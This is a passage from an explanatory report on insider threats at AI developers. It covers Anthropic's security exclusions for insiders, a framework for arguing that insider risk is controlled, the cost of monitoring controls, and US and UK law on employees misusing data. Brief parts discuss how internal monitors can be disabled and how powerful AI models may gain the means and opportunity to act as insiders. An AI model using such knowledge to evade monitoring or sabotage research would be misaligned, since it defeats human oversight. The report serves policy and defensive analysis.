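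Such reviews still depend heavily on the developer's cooperation. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, has been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. It did not demand one for the August report. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The reviewers must then have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there.

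For the August report, Anthropic published a review by one of its own models, Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents and finished in 24 minutes. According to the review, one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic accepted this criticism as fair. This is better than no review, but an insider able to tamper with the company's models could also tamper with the reviewer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company's roadmap and risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

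### The insiders Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic has said openly which insiders its defenses may not stop. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is its set of safeguards for models that could substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first used these safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and announced this in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

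That same month, on May 14, the company narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very capable employees under a foreign government's control.

In February 2026, Anthropic defined "sophisticated insiders" as those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The term refers to their access, not to unusual skill, and covers the employees best placed to steal the weights.

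The excluded insiders still need a colleague's approval, and limits on how fast data can leave the network make it slow to copy several terabytes of weights. Anthropic doesn't claim that these measures would be enough. Limits on data transfer also wouldn't stop the theft of a secret that fits in an email.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that weapon makers are more likely to get help by tricking a public model than from stolen weights. It added that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights do not affect the risk much. This argument is reasonable for amateur weapon makers but much weaker for a foreign government or competitor that wants the model itself, because one successful thief would be enough.

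The exclusion still applied in August 2026, when Anthropic said that no leading developer could stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic listed ten security controls but withheld caveats about six from the public, without saying which.

Anthropic's long-term aim is more demanding. Its July 2026 policy recommends controls that would bind every insider "up to and including the company's CEO" once AI can automate the work of large research teams. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. It does plan to have central records of all critical development work by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by people and models. It also aims to complete most of a list of wider security improvements by July 1, 2027, but that may be too late, since it thinks AI could automate such research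 as soon as early 2027.

OpenAI's safety framework, which Delaney and colleagues quote, is more ambitious and calls for safeguards that can withstand malicious people both inside and outside the company. But the accounts of OpenAI's shared repository suggest that such a statement is weak evidence of what a company does in practice.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues propose a standard way for developers to argue that they have insider risk under control. A developer would give evidence on whether insiders have the means and motive to do harm, and the opportunity to do it undetected.

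| Factor | What it means for an insider | Evidence proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Skills and resources, plus any help from internal models | Experiments comparing internal with public models; tests of dangerous abilities; whether models refuse clearly harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Willingness to misuse access | Background checks for high-risk roles; breaches of security rules; number of people flagged |
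| Opportunity | A chance to act without being stopped or caught | Number of people with each kind of access, including to helpful-only models; logging; approval rules; simulated insider attacks; past incidents |

A developer would have to show that internal use adds little to the risk from AI that is already public, but not that the risk is zero. It would also have to present the strongest objections to its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence. If new facts significantly undermined the argument, the developer would have 14 days to submit a full update.

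Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve, because a company can no longer rely on its staff's lack of skill if an internal model can guide a novice through a cyberattack. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when testers regularly try to defeat the controls. In the long run, they expect motive to matter most, mainly because powerful AI models may have both the means and the opportunity. This seems less convincing for human insiders, since vetting has little evidence behind it and no experiment can show that an employee will still be loyal in three years. Their opportunity will probably remain better to measure than their motive.

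The framework is also about catastrophes, such as weapons development, stolen weights and sabotaged research, so it fits everyday misuse less well. A reviewer doesn't need a powerful model to read a celebrity's chats, so comparing internal models with public ones doesn't help assess that risk. A developer could still use the evidence on opportunity, for example by counting how many people can open users' conversations and how often they do.

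Delaney and colleagues want developers to describe their safeguards against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, separate from what they report about misbehaving AI. Publishing the access rules, monitoring and vetting could help a malicious insider evade them, which is also why companies rarely publish the results of simulated break-ins. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest publishing high-level summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties.

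Secrecy is easier to justify as a defense against a newcomer or a spy who has not yet applied for a job than against the administrator who runs the controls and already knows their gaps. It also prevents users and independent researchers from judging a company's assurances, so the annex is useful only if regulators have the skill and legal power to question it. Existing laws require some reporting on internal use but let the developer decide much of what to include. A reasonable compromise might be to publish how many people have each kind of access, which would help a thief little, and keep the technical details confidential.

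### What the controls cost

Researchers work faster when they can read each other's code, try any model and run experiments without asking permission. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It has since built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

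Monitoring can reduce employees' privacy. A system that records all critical work and uses AI to look for suspicious people may also reveal who is ill, looking for another job or unhappy with the leadership, and managers could use it against critics. The 50 false alarms in the example could lead to investigations of 50 innocent people. A developer can reduce the harm by giving the records to a small team outside the normal chain of command, allowing searches only for listed reasons, and logging the searches.

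Somebody still has to be able to turn a control off, because software breaks and monitors sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic has acknowledged that its internal monitoring can be disabled in simple ways, which it described only in the unredacted version of its August report.

Developers can require a second approval before anyone disables a monitor, and automatically alert people who don't report to the administrator who disabled it. They can also treat an unexpected lack of flags as a warning sign. On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, the system recorded no flags from the filters for eleven months while they were off, even though some of the platforms' users were paid to provoke dangerous answers.

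## When does an insider's misuse become a crime?

No general American law makes it a crime to misuse an oversight power, so prosecutors have to show that the insider committed a specific offense. The obvious candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. It prohibits obtaining information by intentionally getting into a computer "without authorization", or by using it in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The law covers practically every computer connected to the internet. For years, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether it applies to an employee who has a valid login but a bad reason for using it.

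### A police officer looks up a license plate

The US Supreme Court mostly settled this question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and complained to the sheriff's office, and the FBI then used Albo to test what Van Buren would do for money. Albo offered him about $5,000 to look up the license plate of a woman he had supposedly met at a strip club, to make sure she wasn't an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own login and found a record that the FBI had created.

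His department had trained him not to use the database for personal purposes, so he knew he was breaking its rules. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3.

The outcome depended on the word "so" in the CFAA's definition of exceeding authorized access. The definition covers people who use their access to a computer to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The government took "so" to include the circumstances of the search. On that reading, an officer who could look up plates only for police work was not entitled to look one up for a bribe. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, thought that "so" referred only to the method already mentioned in the definition, which is using a computer that the person may access. On her reading, it matters only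 whether the person could use the computer to get that information at all.

Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. An employee who is allowed to open Folder Y but not Folder X commits the offense under this provision by opening Folder X, but can open Folder Y for any reason without committing it.

She also pointed out that a 1984 version of the law expressly covered people who used their access for purposes beyond their authorization, and that Congress removed those words two years later. Under the government's reading, she argued, millions of people would be criminals for reading the news or sending a personal email on an office computer. Guilt would also depend on how an employer worded its policy. A ban on opening a database for private purposes differs little from a ban on using its contents for private purposes, but only the first restricts access, so only breaking the first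 would be a crime.

A reviewer at an AI developer who opens her former husband's chats is in much the same position as Van Buren. If her login gives her access to every conversation and her job sometimes requires her to read them, she probably doesn't violate the CFAA, even if the company clearly forbids snooping.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that what a person is entitled to do always depends on the circumstances. A valet may drive a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. Property law has long applied this principle to people who exceed an owner's consent, and Thomas saw no reason to think Congress wanted a weaker rule for computers.

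He also thought the majority's reading led to odd results. Under it, a credit-card company's employee who is forbidden to look at customers' purchases commits a crime if he looks up his ex-wife's. If the company lets him see such records when an account has been flagged for possible fraud, looking up hers is no longer a crime. Yet someone who opens a forbidden games folder to play solitaire is a criminal. The credit-card example fits the review of flagged chats almost exactly, because the permission reviewers need to do their job also takes their snooping outside the Act.

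Barrett replied that Thomas's examples work only without the word "so". Thomas seems right that the line is odd, but his reading would let any employer create federal crimes by writing a strict computer policy.

### What courts and prosecutors have done since

In a footnote, the majority left open whether only a technical barrier can put information off limits under the CFAA, or whether a contract or workplace policy can too. If a developer's software lets all engineers open a folder but the company forbids it, it is unclear in much of the country whether an engineer who opens the folder violates the CFAA.

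The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, gave a narrow answer in October 2025. NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025) reproduces the ruling. Nicole Durenleau, an employee of the debt-collection firm NRA Group, was at home with COVID and needed a password for an urgent task. She gave her login to a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, who logged in as Durenleau, opened a spreadsheet of passwords and emailed it to her the next day. This broke several company rules, including one against sharing passwords.

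NRA Group sued both women under the CFAA, which allows civil claims as well as prosecutions, and lost. The court held that without evidence of "code-based hacking", the Act does not cover current employees who break computer-use policies. Because the Act has to mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases, a ruling for the company would have made the women's conduct a federal crime.

The judges added that even if Badaczewski had lacked authorization, she hadn't exceeded it intentionally, because she believed she was doing what her supervisors wanted. That reasoning could also help an engineer who carries out an improper order in good faith.

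NRA Group told the Supreme Court that the Third Circuit had settled a question *Van Buren* deliberately left open. It cited passages from two older appeals court rulings suggesting that an employee who copies information under a colleague's login obtains it in an unauthorized manner. Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm’s Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 30, 2026. Declining to hear a case doesn't endorse the ruling below. The Third Circuit's ruling binds only the federal courts in that circuit, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is in the Ninth Circuit.

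Federal prosecutors have adopted a similar limit. Under the US Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, its charging policy for the CFAA since May 2022, they will not charge someone with exceeding authorized access unless code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person had no permission to enter the area in question under any conditions. The policy makes a narrow exception for written rules that ban someone from particular files in all circumstances, but not for rules that allow access for work and forbid it for pleasure. Prosecutors may also charge someone who keeps using a computer after a person with authority has expressly revoked their access, for instance in a clear written order. Defendants can't enforce the policy in court, and a later administration could change it.

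Access controls can therefore determine whether snooping is a crime, as well as whether it is possible. If the review software opens only the conversations assigned to each reviewer, a reviewer who bypasses that restriction to read other conversations has entered an area closed to her. If the software opens every conversation and the company relies on a written policy, a reviewer who breaks the policy probably hasn't. The case is harder if the software opens a conversation after she types in a reason. Even if the reason was false, a court might find that her access was authorized because the software let her in.

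### Reading stored messages and intercepting live ones

The Stored Communications Act, also from 1986, seems better suited to a snooping reviewer because it protects messages. Counsel Stack's *Unlawful access to stored communications* lists the elements of the offense. The person must intentionally access a facility that provides an electronic communication service, without authorization or by exceeding their authorization, and by doing so obtain, alter or block access to a communication in electronic storage. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or more if the motive was, for example, commercial gain.

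But the Act has a large exception for conduct authorized by the company that provides the service, according to the official text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. A developer can therefore let its staff read the chats it stores. If an executive orders them to read a critic's chats, the company has arguably authorized that as well.

The exception is less certain to protect a reviewer who acts alone. A prosecutor could argue that the company authorized her to read flagged conversations, not to look up her former husband. Courts differ on a closely related point. The handbook chapter *Stored Communications Act (SCA)* explains that federal courts in eastern Pennsylvania apply the Act to unauthorized access but not to the misuse of messages a person was allowed to open. Other courts read the Act more broadly.

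It's also unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it with services such as email in mind, where the provider carries messages between people, but someone who types a question into ChatGPT is writing to the provider's own product. A court might decide that a chatbot isn't an electronic communication service, or that an old chat isn't in "electronic storage", which the Act defines narrowly.

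The Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a spoken, telephone or electronic communication, which means using a device to acquire its contents. For electronic messages, most courts require that the interception happen during transmission. Reading yesterday's chat would not count, but secretly copying chats as users type them might. The Act exempts what a provider's employees do in the normal course of their work if it is necessary to run or protect the service. It also exempts anyone who takes part in the conversation or has a participant's consent, unless they intend to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A developer might argue that it takes part in every chat with its own model.

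A hidden recorder fits the Wiretap Act much better, which explains the charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room. Prosecutors have to prove intent, and the Los Angeles Times reports that their complaint cites questions asked of an AI chatbot, from an account associated with his wife, about how to capture audio and listen live. If he recorded any meetings he attended, the Act's exemption for participants could apply to those recordings. California law is stricter and requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

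### Secrets, fraud and foreign governments

Other federal offenses depend on what insiders take or whom they serve, so a valid login is a much weaker defense.

To prove theft of a trade secret, prosecutors must show that someone knowingly took, copied or passed on the secret without authorization. The person must have meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or known that the theft would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. For economic espionage, prosecutors must instead show that the person intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Linwei Ding was convicted of both crimes even though Google employed him to work on the data centers whose designs he copied.

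Information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it and it has economic value because others don't know it. Model weights would almost certainly qualify, but passwords may not. The Third Circuit rejected NRA Group's trade-secret claim because, as the law firm Littler explains, there was no evidence that a formula or algorithm had produced the passwords, so they had no independent economic value. A user's chat about her divorce is probably not the developer's trade secret either, and a reviewer who reads it out of jealousy isn't seeking economic benefit. A defendant might also argue that a company hasn't taken reasonable measures if it lets most of its engineers read most of its code, although the law doesn't require perfect measures.

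Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deceiving someone about something important, an intent to defraud, and the use of interstate communications such as the internet. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a company's confidential business information can count as property. An employee who secretly profits from it can therefore commit fraud even if the company loses no money. This helps prosecutors in cases like that of the Google engineer accused of betting on search data.

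A related offense, honest-services fraud, covers employees who betray their employer in return for bribes or kickbacks. The jury convicted Van Buren of this too, but the appeals court overturned the conviction because of a 2016 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed what counts as an official act in bribery cases. That ruling concerns public officials, so it probably wouldn't help a bribed employee of a private company.

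If a foreign government is paying the insider, prosecutors may not need to prove a computer crime. Someone acts as an unregistered foreign agent by agreeing to operate in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without first notifying the attorney general. The law exempts diplomats and ordinary lawful business. Prosecutors must prove the agreement, and sympathy for the government isn't enough, but they don't have to show that the agent passed on any information. That helped them in the case of the former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo, because investigators never recovered his messages.

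### California's broader statute

California Penal Code section 502 may fill part of the gap that *Van Buren* left. It contains a list of offenses, and three of them are especially relevant to insiders:

- knowingly accessing a computer and, without permission, taking, copying or using data from it
- knowingly accessing a computer and, without permission, adding, altering or deleting data
- knowingly and without permission helping to provide someone with a means of access that violates the section

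In the first two, "without permission" describes what the person does with the data, not how they got access to it. The Ninth Circuit relied on this wording in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) when it held that the statute covers people who log in with a valid password and then take or use the data improperly. On that reading, the reviewer could be guilty in California even if her login gave her access to every conversation.

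Section 502 does not apply to acts within the scope of a person's lawful employment, which it defines as acts reasonably necessary to perform their work assignment. Reading a former husband's chats does not seem to meet that definition. But in *Chrisman v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), a California appeals court found no violation by a police officer who had looked up celebrities and his girlfriend on a department computer. The court considered the section a law against hacking and thought the officer was acting within the scope of his employment even though he was misusing the system. The California Supreme Court does not seem to have resolved the conflict between this decision and the Ninth Circuit's reading, which state courts don't have to follow on state law.

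### How British law differs

British law covers more misuse by people with access. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits the basic offense by making a computer perform a function in order to access a program or data, knowing that this access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if the person has neither the right to control that kind of access nor the consent of someone who has that right.

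The English courts at first read this much as the US Supreme Court later read the CFAA. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell and Another* (1997), two police officers had obtained details of cars from the police computer for private reasons. The High Court held that people with general authority to use a computer do not commit the offense by extracting data for an unauthorized purpose.

Two years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a broader view in *Regina v Bow Street Magistrates ex parte Government of the United States*, usually known as *Allison*. The United States wanted to extradite Allison, whom it accused of conspiring with an insider at American Express. According to SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), the insider was a credit analyst who had opened customer accounts without authority. The Lords held that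 employees, as well as outside hackers, can commit the offense. XpertHR's *Computer misuse* summarizes the principle that authority to access one piece of data does not extend to other data of the same kind.

If the company authorizes the reviewer to open only the conversations assigned to her, she has no authority to open her former husband's, even if the software would let her. *Allison* is less helpful to prosecutors if one of his conversations is assigned to her and she reads it with a private interest. She has authority to open that conversation, so the reasoning in *Bignell* may still protect her.

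Prosecutors can also use a data protection offense that doesn't require a computer. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 (*Part 6 Enforcement*, 2018) makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the controller, the organization that decides how and why to use the data. Inducing someone else to disclose the data and selling data obtained in this way are also offenses. Defendants have a defense if they prove, for example, that they reasonably believed the controller would have consented, or that their conduct was necessary to detect a crime or justified in the public interest.

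Section 170 has its own weaknesses. Courts can impose only a fine. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, normally brings the prosecutions, and *Why is the ICO so quiet about prosecutions?*, a post on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, criticizes the ICO's website for not telling victims how to report an offense. The offense also depends on whether the company consented, not the user. If the company's leadership orders staff to read a critic's chats, the company has presumably consented and the offense doesn't apply, although the company may still be breaking other data protection rules.

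### Three invented cases

Suppose a reviewer whose login gives her access to every conversation reads an ex-partner's chats, though nobody assigned them to her. Suppose also that an engineer who maintains a system prompt adds a line praising a politician without the approval company policy requires, and that a contractor lends a friend outside the company a login to an unreleased model. None of them has taken a bribe or worked for a foreign government. The table gives the likely result in each case.

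| Case | US federal law | California section 502 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads an ex-partner's chats | CFAA unlikely; Stored Communications Act arguable | Arguable; *Christensen* and *Chrisman* point in opposite directions | Probably an offense under both Acts |
| Engineer makes an unapproved political edit | Unlikely if only a policy forbade it; stronger if she bypassed a technical lock | Arguable, as altering data without permission | Computer Misuse Act arguable; section 170 doesn't apply, because the edit involves no personal data |
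| Contractor lends a login | Strong CFAA case against the friend; the contractor could be guilty of helping | Strong against both | Strong against the friend under the Computer Misuse Act; the contractor could be guilty of helping |

The loaned login is the easiest case because the friend never had permission from anyone entitled to give it. The Third Circuit's ruling for Durenleau and Badaczewski wouldn't help him much, since both women were employees. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of David Nosal, whose associates used a current employee's login to get into their former employer's database after the company revoked their own access. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the friend knew the facts that made his access unauthorized, which could be difficult if the contractor told him that the company allowed guests.

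The political edit is the hardest case. The CFAA's definition of exceeding authorized access covers altering information as well as obtaining it, but only if the information was off limits to the insider. xAI didn't explain whether the person who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed software that blocked unreviewed changes or just ignored a rule, and the legal result could depend on that.

Prosecutors might instead use a part of the CFAA that makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorization by sending it a command. A person who is allowed to use the computer can still commit this offense if they had no permission to cause the damage. The Fifth Circuit applied it in *United States v. Thomas* (2017) to an IT worker who had full access to his employer's systems and deleted files before he quit. The Act defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability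 of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting files clearly meets that definition, but making a chatbot flatter one politician while it otherwise runs normally may not, and no court seems to have decided the point. If the company's owner had asked for the line, the engineer would have had permission to add it, and the charge would probably fail.

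## Whom can an injured person or company sue?

A conviction punishes the insider but often leaves the victim without compensation. A victim who wants money, or a court order to stop the misuse, usually has to bring a civil claim. If a reviewer at an AI developer reads her former husband's chats, he can sue her for reading them, or he can sue the developer, which has the money to pay damages.

### Claims against the reviewer

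Intrusion upon seclusion, a privacy claim that most American states recognize, fits his case best. In California he would have to prove that she intentionally intruded on a place, conversation or matter that he reasonably expected to be private, and that a reasonable person would find the intrusion highly offensive. He would not have to prove that she told anyone what she read. He can recover damages for emotional distress even if he lost no money, and punitive damages if she acted with malice.

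She would probably answer that the developer had warned him that staff read some conversations. He could reply that he had accepted review by a stranger looking for threats, not by his former wife. Her motive would matter too, and jealousy is a much worse excuse than the employer's in *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009). In that case, the California Supreme Court ruled against two employees of a children's home whose employer had hidden a camera in their office. The court held that the employer had intruded on their privacy, but not offensively enough to be liable, because it was trying to catch someone who viewed pornography there at night and never recorded the two women.

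The Stored Communications Act, the federal law against unauthorized access to stored messages, also allows civil claims. The plaintiff must show that the defendant broke the Act knowingly or intentionally. The handbook chapter *§ 8.04 Civil Violations (Section 2707)* (2020) explains that the plaintiff must also show that the defendant obtained a communication in "electronic storage", because the Act doesn't protect all digital material. A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages plus any profits the defendant made from the violation. Under the provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 18*, a person entitled to recover gets at least $1,000, and the court may add punitive damages for a willful violation and award attorney's fees.

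Two federal appeals courts have held that a plaintiff without actual damages can't claim the $1,000 minimum. The Eleventh Circuit did so in *Vista Marketing v. Burkett* (2016), a case about a woman who read emails from her husband's company during their divorce, though Judge Rosenbaum's opinion for the court also said that Congress had left damages under the Act almost entirely to the jury. The Fourth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about the minimum in 2009. Both courts relied on the phrase "entitled to recover", which the Supreme Court had read in the same way in a similar privacy law. Some federal trial courts disagree, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, does not seem to have decided the question.

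The Act's exceptions could also defeat the former husband's claim. They cover conduct that the provider authorizes and, in the text on govinfo, conduct that a user authorizes for his own messages. A reviewer could argue that the former husband authorized the reading when he accepted the terms for his account, but those terms probably don't authorize reading for private reasons.

The CFAA is less useful to him. Even if a court found that she had exceeded her authorized access, which is doubtful after *Van Buren*, he would normally have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that the Act's definition of loss focuses on technological harm, such as the cost of repairing corrupted files, and reading his chats causes no such harm. The Act is mainly useful to companies that have paid for an investigation.

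California has two more statutes. One, Penal Code section 502, lets the owner of data sue for compensation, an injunction and attorney's fees, with punitive damages for malice or fraud. A user must show some damage or loss, and that he counts as the data's owner under the statute. A developer might dispute his ownership even if its terms say that users own their content.

Plaintiffs can recover much more under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which allows $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater, and doesn't require proof of actual damages. But the act's main provision, like the federal Wiretap Act, covers reading a message in transit, so a reviewer who opens last week's chat probably doesn't violate it.

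The developer could also argue, as under the federal Act, that it takes part in every chat. That defense is weaker when the chatbot runs on another business's website. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let callers proceed with a suit against Google over software that monitored their calls to other companies' customer-service lines. She held that the callers could treat Google as an outsider because it was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes.

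Plaintiffs already bring wiretapping claims against AI developers, though not over snooping by staff. MLex's *Amended US claims filed against OpenAI over alleged wiretapping* (2026) describes an August complaint in which users allege that OpenAI disclosed their information to Google and Meta by putting the two companies' technology into its website's code. The complaint concerns an alleged company practice, which is easier to discover than snooping by one employee.

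### Morrisons and the vengeful auditor

A reviewer may not be able to pay a large judgment, and California law bars insurers from covering willful wrongs. The user will therefore want to hold the reviewer's employer responsible. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if it did nothing wrong itself. British courts have considered how far this liability extends when an employee misuses data out of spite.

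In 2013 the supermarket chain Morrisons disciplined Andrew Skelton, a senior internal auditor, over a minor matter. That November it entrusted him with the payroll data of its whole workforce so that he could pass it to the company's outside auditors. He did, but he also copied the data onto a USB stick and took it home. In January 2014 he put it on a file-sharing website, and he later sent it to newspapers. Proops and Paines (2020), two barristers, describe the leak as revenge for a perceived slight. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison.

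The leak exposed the data of about 100,000 employees. The UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondent)* (2020) puts the number who sued at over 5,500, and CPB Law's *Morrisons v Various Claimants* (2020) puts it at over 9,000. The figures presumably differ because more employees joined as the case went on. They sued for misuse of private information, breach of confidence and breach of the Data Protection Act 1998.

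The trial judge found that Morrisons was not directly liable for the leak, but he held it vicariously liable because he saw an unbroken thread from the task it had given Skelton to the disclosure. The Court of Appeal agreed. Both courts relied on a 2016 case in which Morrisons was liable for a petrol-station attendant's assault on a customer. In that case, Lord Toulson wrote that the attendant's motive was irrelevant.

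On April 1, 2020, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Morrisons. According to Employment Cases Update's *Wm Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, the court asked whether Skelton's wrong was "so closely connected with acts which he was authorised to do" that one could fairly regard it as part of his ordinary employment. The court found that it was not, because Morrisons had authorized Skelton to send the data to its auditors, and publishing the data was not part of that job. It was not enough that the job had given him the opportunity and that one event had led to the next.

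Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, also said that the lower courts had misread the remark about motive. It was highly material that the attendant was at least purporting to do his employer's business when he ordered a customer off the employer's premises, whereas Skelton was trying to hurt his employer.

If British courts treat the reviewer like Skelton, her employer would probably not be vicariously liable, because she was pursuing a private interest. If an executive has a critic's chats read for the company's benefit, the company would probably be vicariously liable. The rule makes sense if vicarious liability is a cost of doing business, since the executive was doing the company's business and the reviewer wasn't. But it also means that the more personal the reviewer's motive was, the weaker her former husband's case against her employer is.

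The court did, however, reject Morrisons' argument that data-protection law excludes vicarious liability. An employer can therefore still be liable to users if an employee breaks that law while doing the job, for example by forwarding a flagged chat to too many colleagues.

### The American test

US courts ask whether the employee acted within the "scope of employment". Under the usual test, an employee acts outside it when following an independent course of conduct not meant to serve any purpose of the employer. This test would have given the same result for Skelton. However, state courts differ in how they apply it, and two cases about medical records show how much this matters.

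An Indiana pharmacist at Walgreens looked up the prescriptions of her boyfriend's former girlfriend. A jury found Walgreens and the pharmacist liable for $1.44 million, and in 2014 a state appeals court upheld the award against the company. The pharmacist acted for private reasons, but looking up prescriptions was the kind of thing Walgreens employed her to do. In New York, a nurse recognized a patient as her sister-in-law's boyfriend and texted the sister-in-law about his sexually transmitted disease. The federal courts considered this personal and outside the nurse's job, and in 2014 the state's highest court refused to hold the clinic liable for such a breach of confidence.

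In California, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong if it was an outgrowth of the job or a risk typical of the business, even if the employee didn't mean to serve the employer. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), the state's supreme court held that a technician's sexual assault on a patient during an ultrasound examination did not meet that test. A reviewer's snooping might meet it, because the developer pays the reviewer to read private conversations and curiosity about them is foreseeable, but a court could reasonably decide either way.

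Many reviewers work for vendors, which makes a claim against the developer harder. A company is generally not vicariously liable for an independent contractor's staff unless it controls how they do the work. The user can sue the vendor, but it may have less money than the developer.

### The developer's own fault

The user can sue the developer without relying on vicarious liability if the developer itself did something wrong. To win a claim for negligent hiring or supervision, he has to prove that the employee was unfit for the job in a way that created a particular risk, that the employer knew or should have known this, and that the risk led to his injury. One unexpected abuse is rarely enough. If the reviewer's colleagues had reported her twice and the developer left her access unchanged, he would have a good case. Anomaly alerts that nobody read would help him for the same reason, so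 monitoring can create evidence against a company that ignores the results.

A contract claim depends on what the developer promised. If it told users that only designated staff may read chats, and only when they need to, one unnecessary reading may break that promise, although some courts treat a privacy policy as information rather than a contract. Recovering money is the bigger difficulty, since courts seldom award damages for distress over a broken contract. OpenAI's 2025 terms also limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. California's supreme court confirmed in April 2025 that a company can't use such a cap to escape responsibility for willful injury, but that rule doesn't extend to an ordinary breach of contract.

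The Stored Communications Act also restricts the provider directly. It bars a company that stores or processes data for the public from knowingly disclosing the contents to anyone, but only if the customer sent the data solely for storage or processing and the company is not authorized to read it for other purposes (US Government Publishing Office [GPO], 2010). Developers usually reserve the right to read chats for safety or training, so this ban may not cover those chats. A separate ban covers messages in electronic storage with a communication service, but again it is unclear whether a chatbot is one.

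European users have a better claim. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles a person to compensation for financial or non-financial damage caused by a breach of the regulation. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the person must have suffered damage, but that the damage need not be serious. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the court added that a company can't excuse itself merely by showing that someone under its authority disobeyed instructions.

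That is nearly the opposite of the result in *Morrisons*. A developer might still argue that an employee who reads chats for private purposes is no longer acting under its authority. The user would then have to base the claim on the developer's poor access controls. Awards are often small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 each for people who had merely lost control of data taken from Facebook, which would come to €20,000 for 200 people. A person whose former wife had read about his illness should get considerably more.

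California's closest equivalent is the data-breach action in its consumer privacy act. Since January 2025 it has allowed damages of $107 to $799 per person per incident, or actual damages if higher. The user must show that someone without authorization both accessed the user's data and stole, removed or disclosed it, and that the company's failure to maintain reasonable security caused this. The action covers only certain kinds of unencrypted data, such as a name together with a Social Security number or medical information, and not other sensitive material such as a chat about a divorce.

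### One reviewer, 200 users

Suppose one reviewer in California improperly reads the chats of 200 users, once each, and keeps no copies. The table shows the most the users could recover in total statutory sums if every user won, counting one violation per user.

| Claim | Calculation | What could reduce it to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act | 200 × $1,000 = $200,000 | No proof of actual damages; the provider's authorization; a ruling that the Act doesn't cover chatbots |
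| California Invasion of Privacy Act | 200 × $5,000 = $1,000,000 | She read stored chats, not messages in transit; the developer took part in the conversation |
| California data-breach action | 200 × $107 to $799 = $21,400 to $159,800 | She only read the chats; they held none of the listed data; security was reasonable |

The federal figure could fall to $12,000 in minimum awards if a court follows the Fourth and Eleventh Circuits and only 12 of the 200 can prove actual damages. Punitive damages and attorney's fees might then exceed those awards.

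The California figure depends mostly on whether the reviewer intercepted anything. Suppose the users have a 20% chance of winning that point and, if they do, a 50% chance of overcoming the developer's other defenses. Their million-dollar claim is then worth about $100,000 on average (0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000,000), or $500 each before costs. Both percentages are invented, and the first may be too high. If a court counted each reading as a separate violation, five readings per user would raise the maximum to $5 million.

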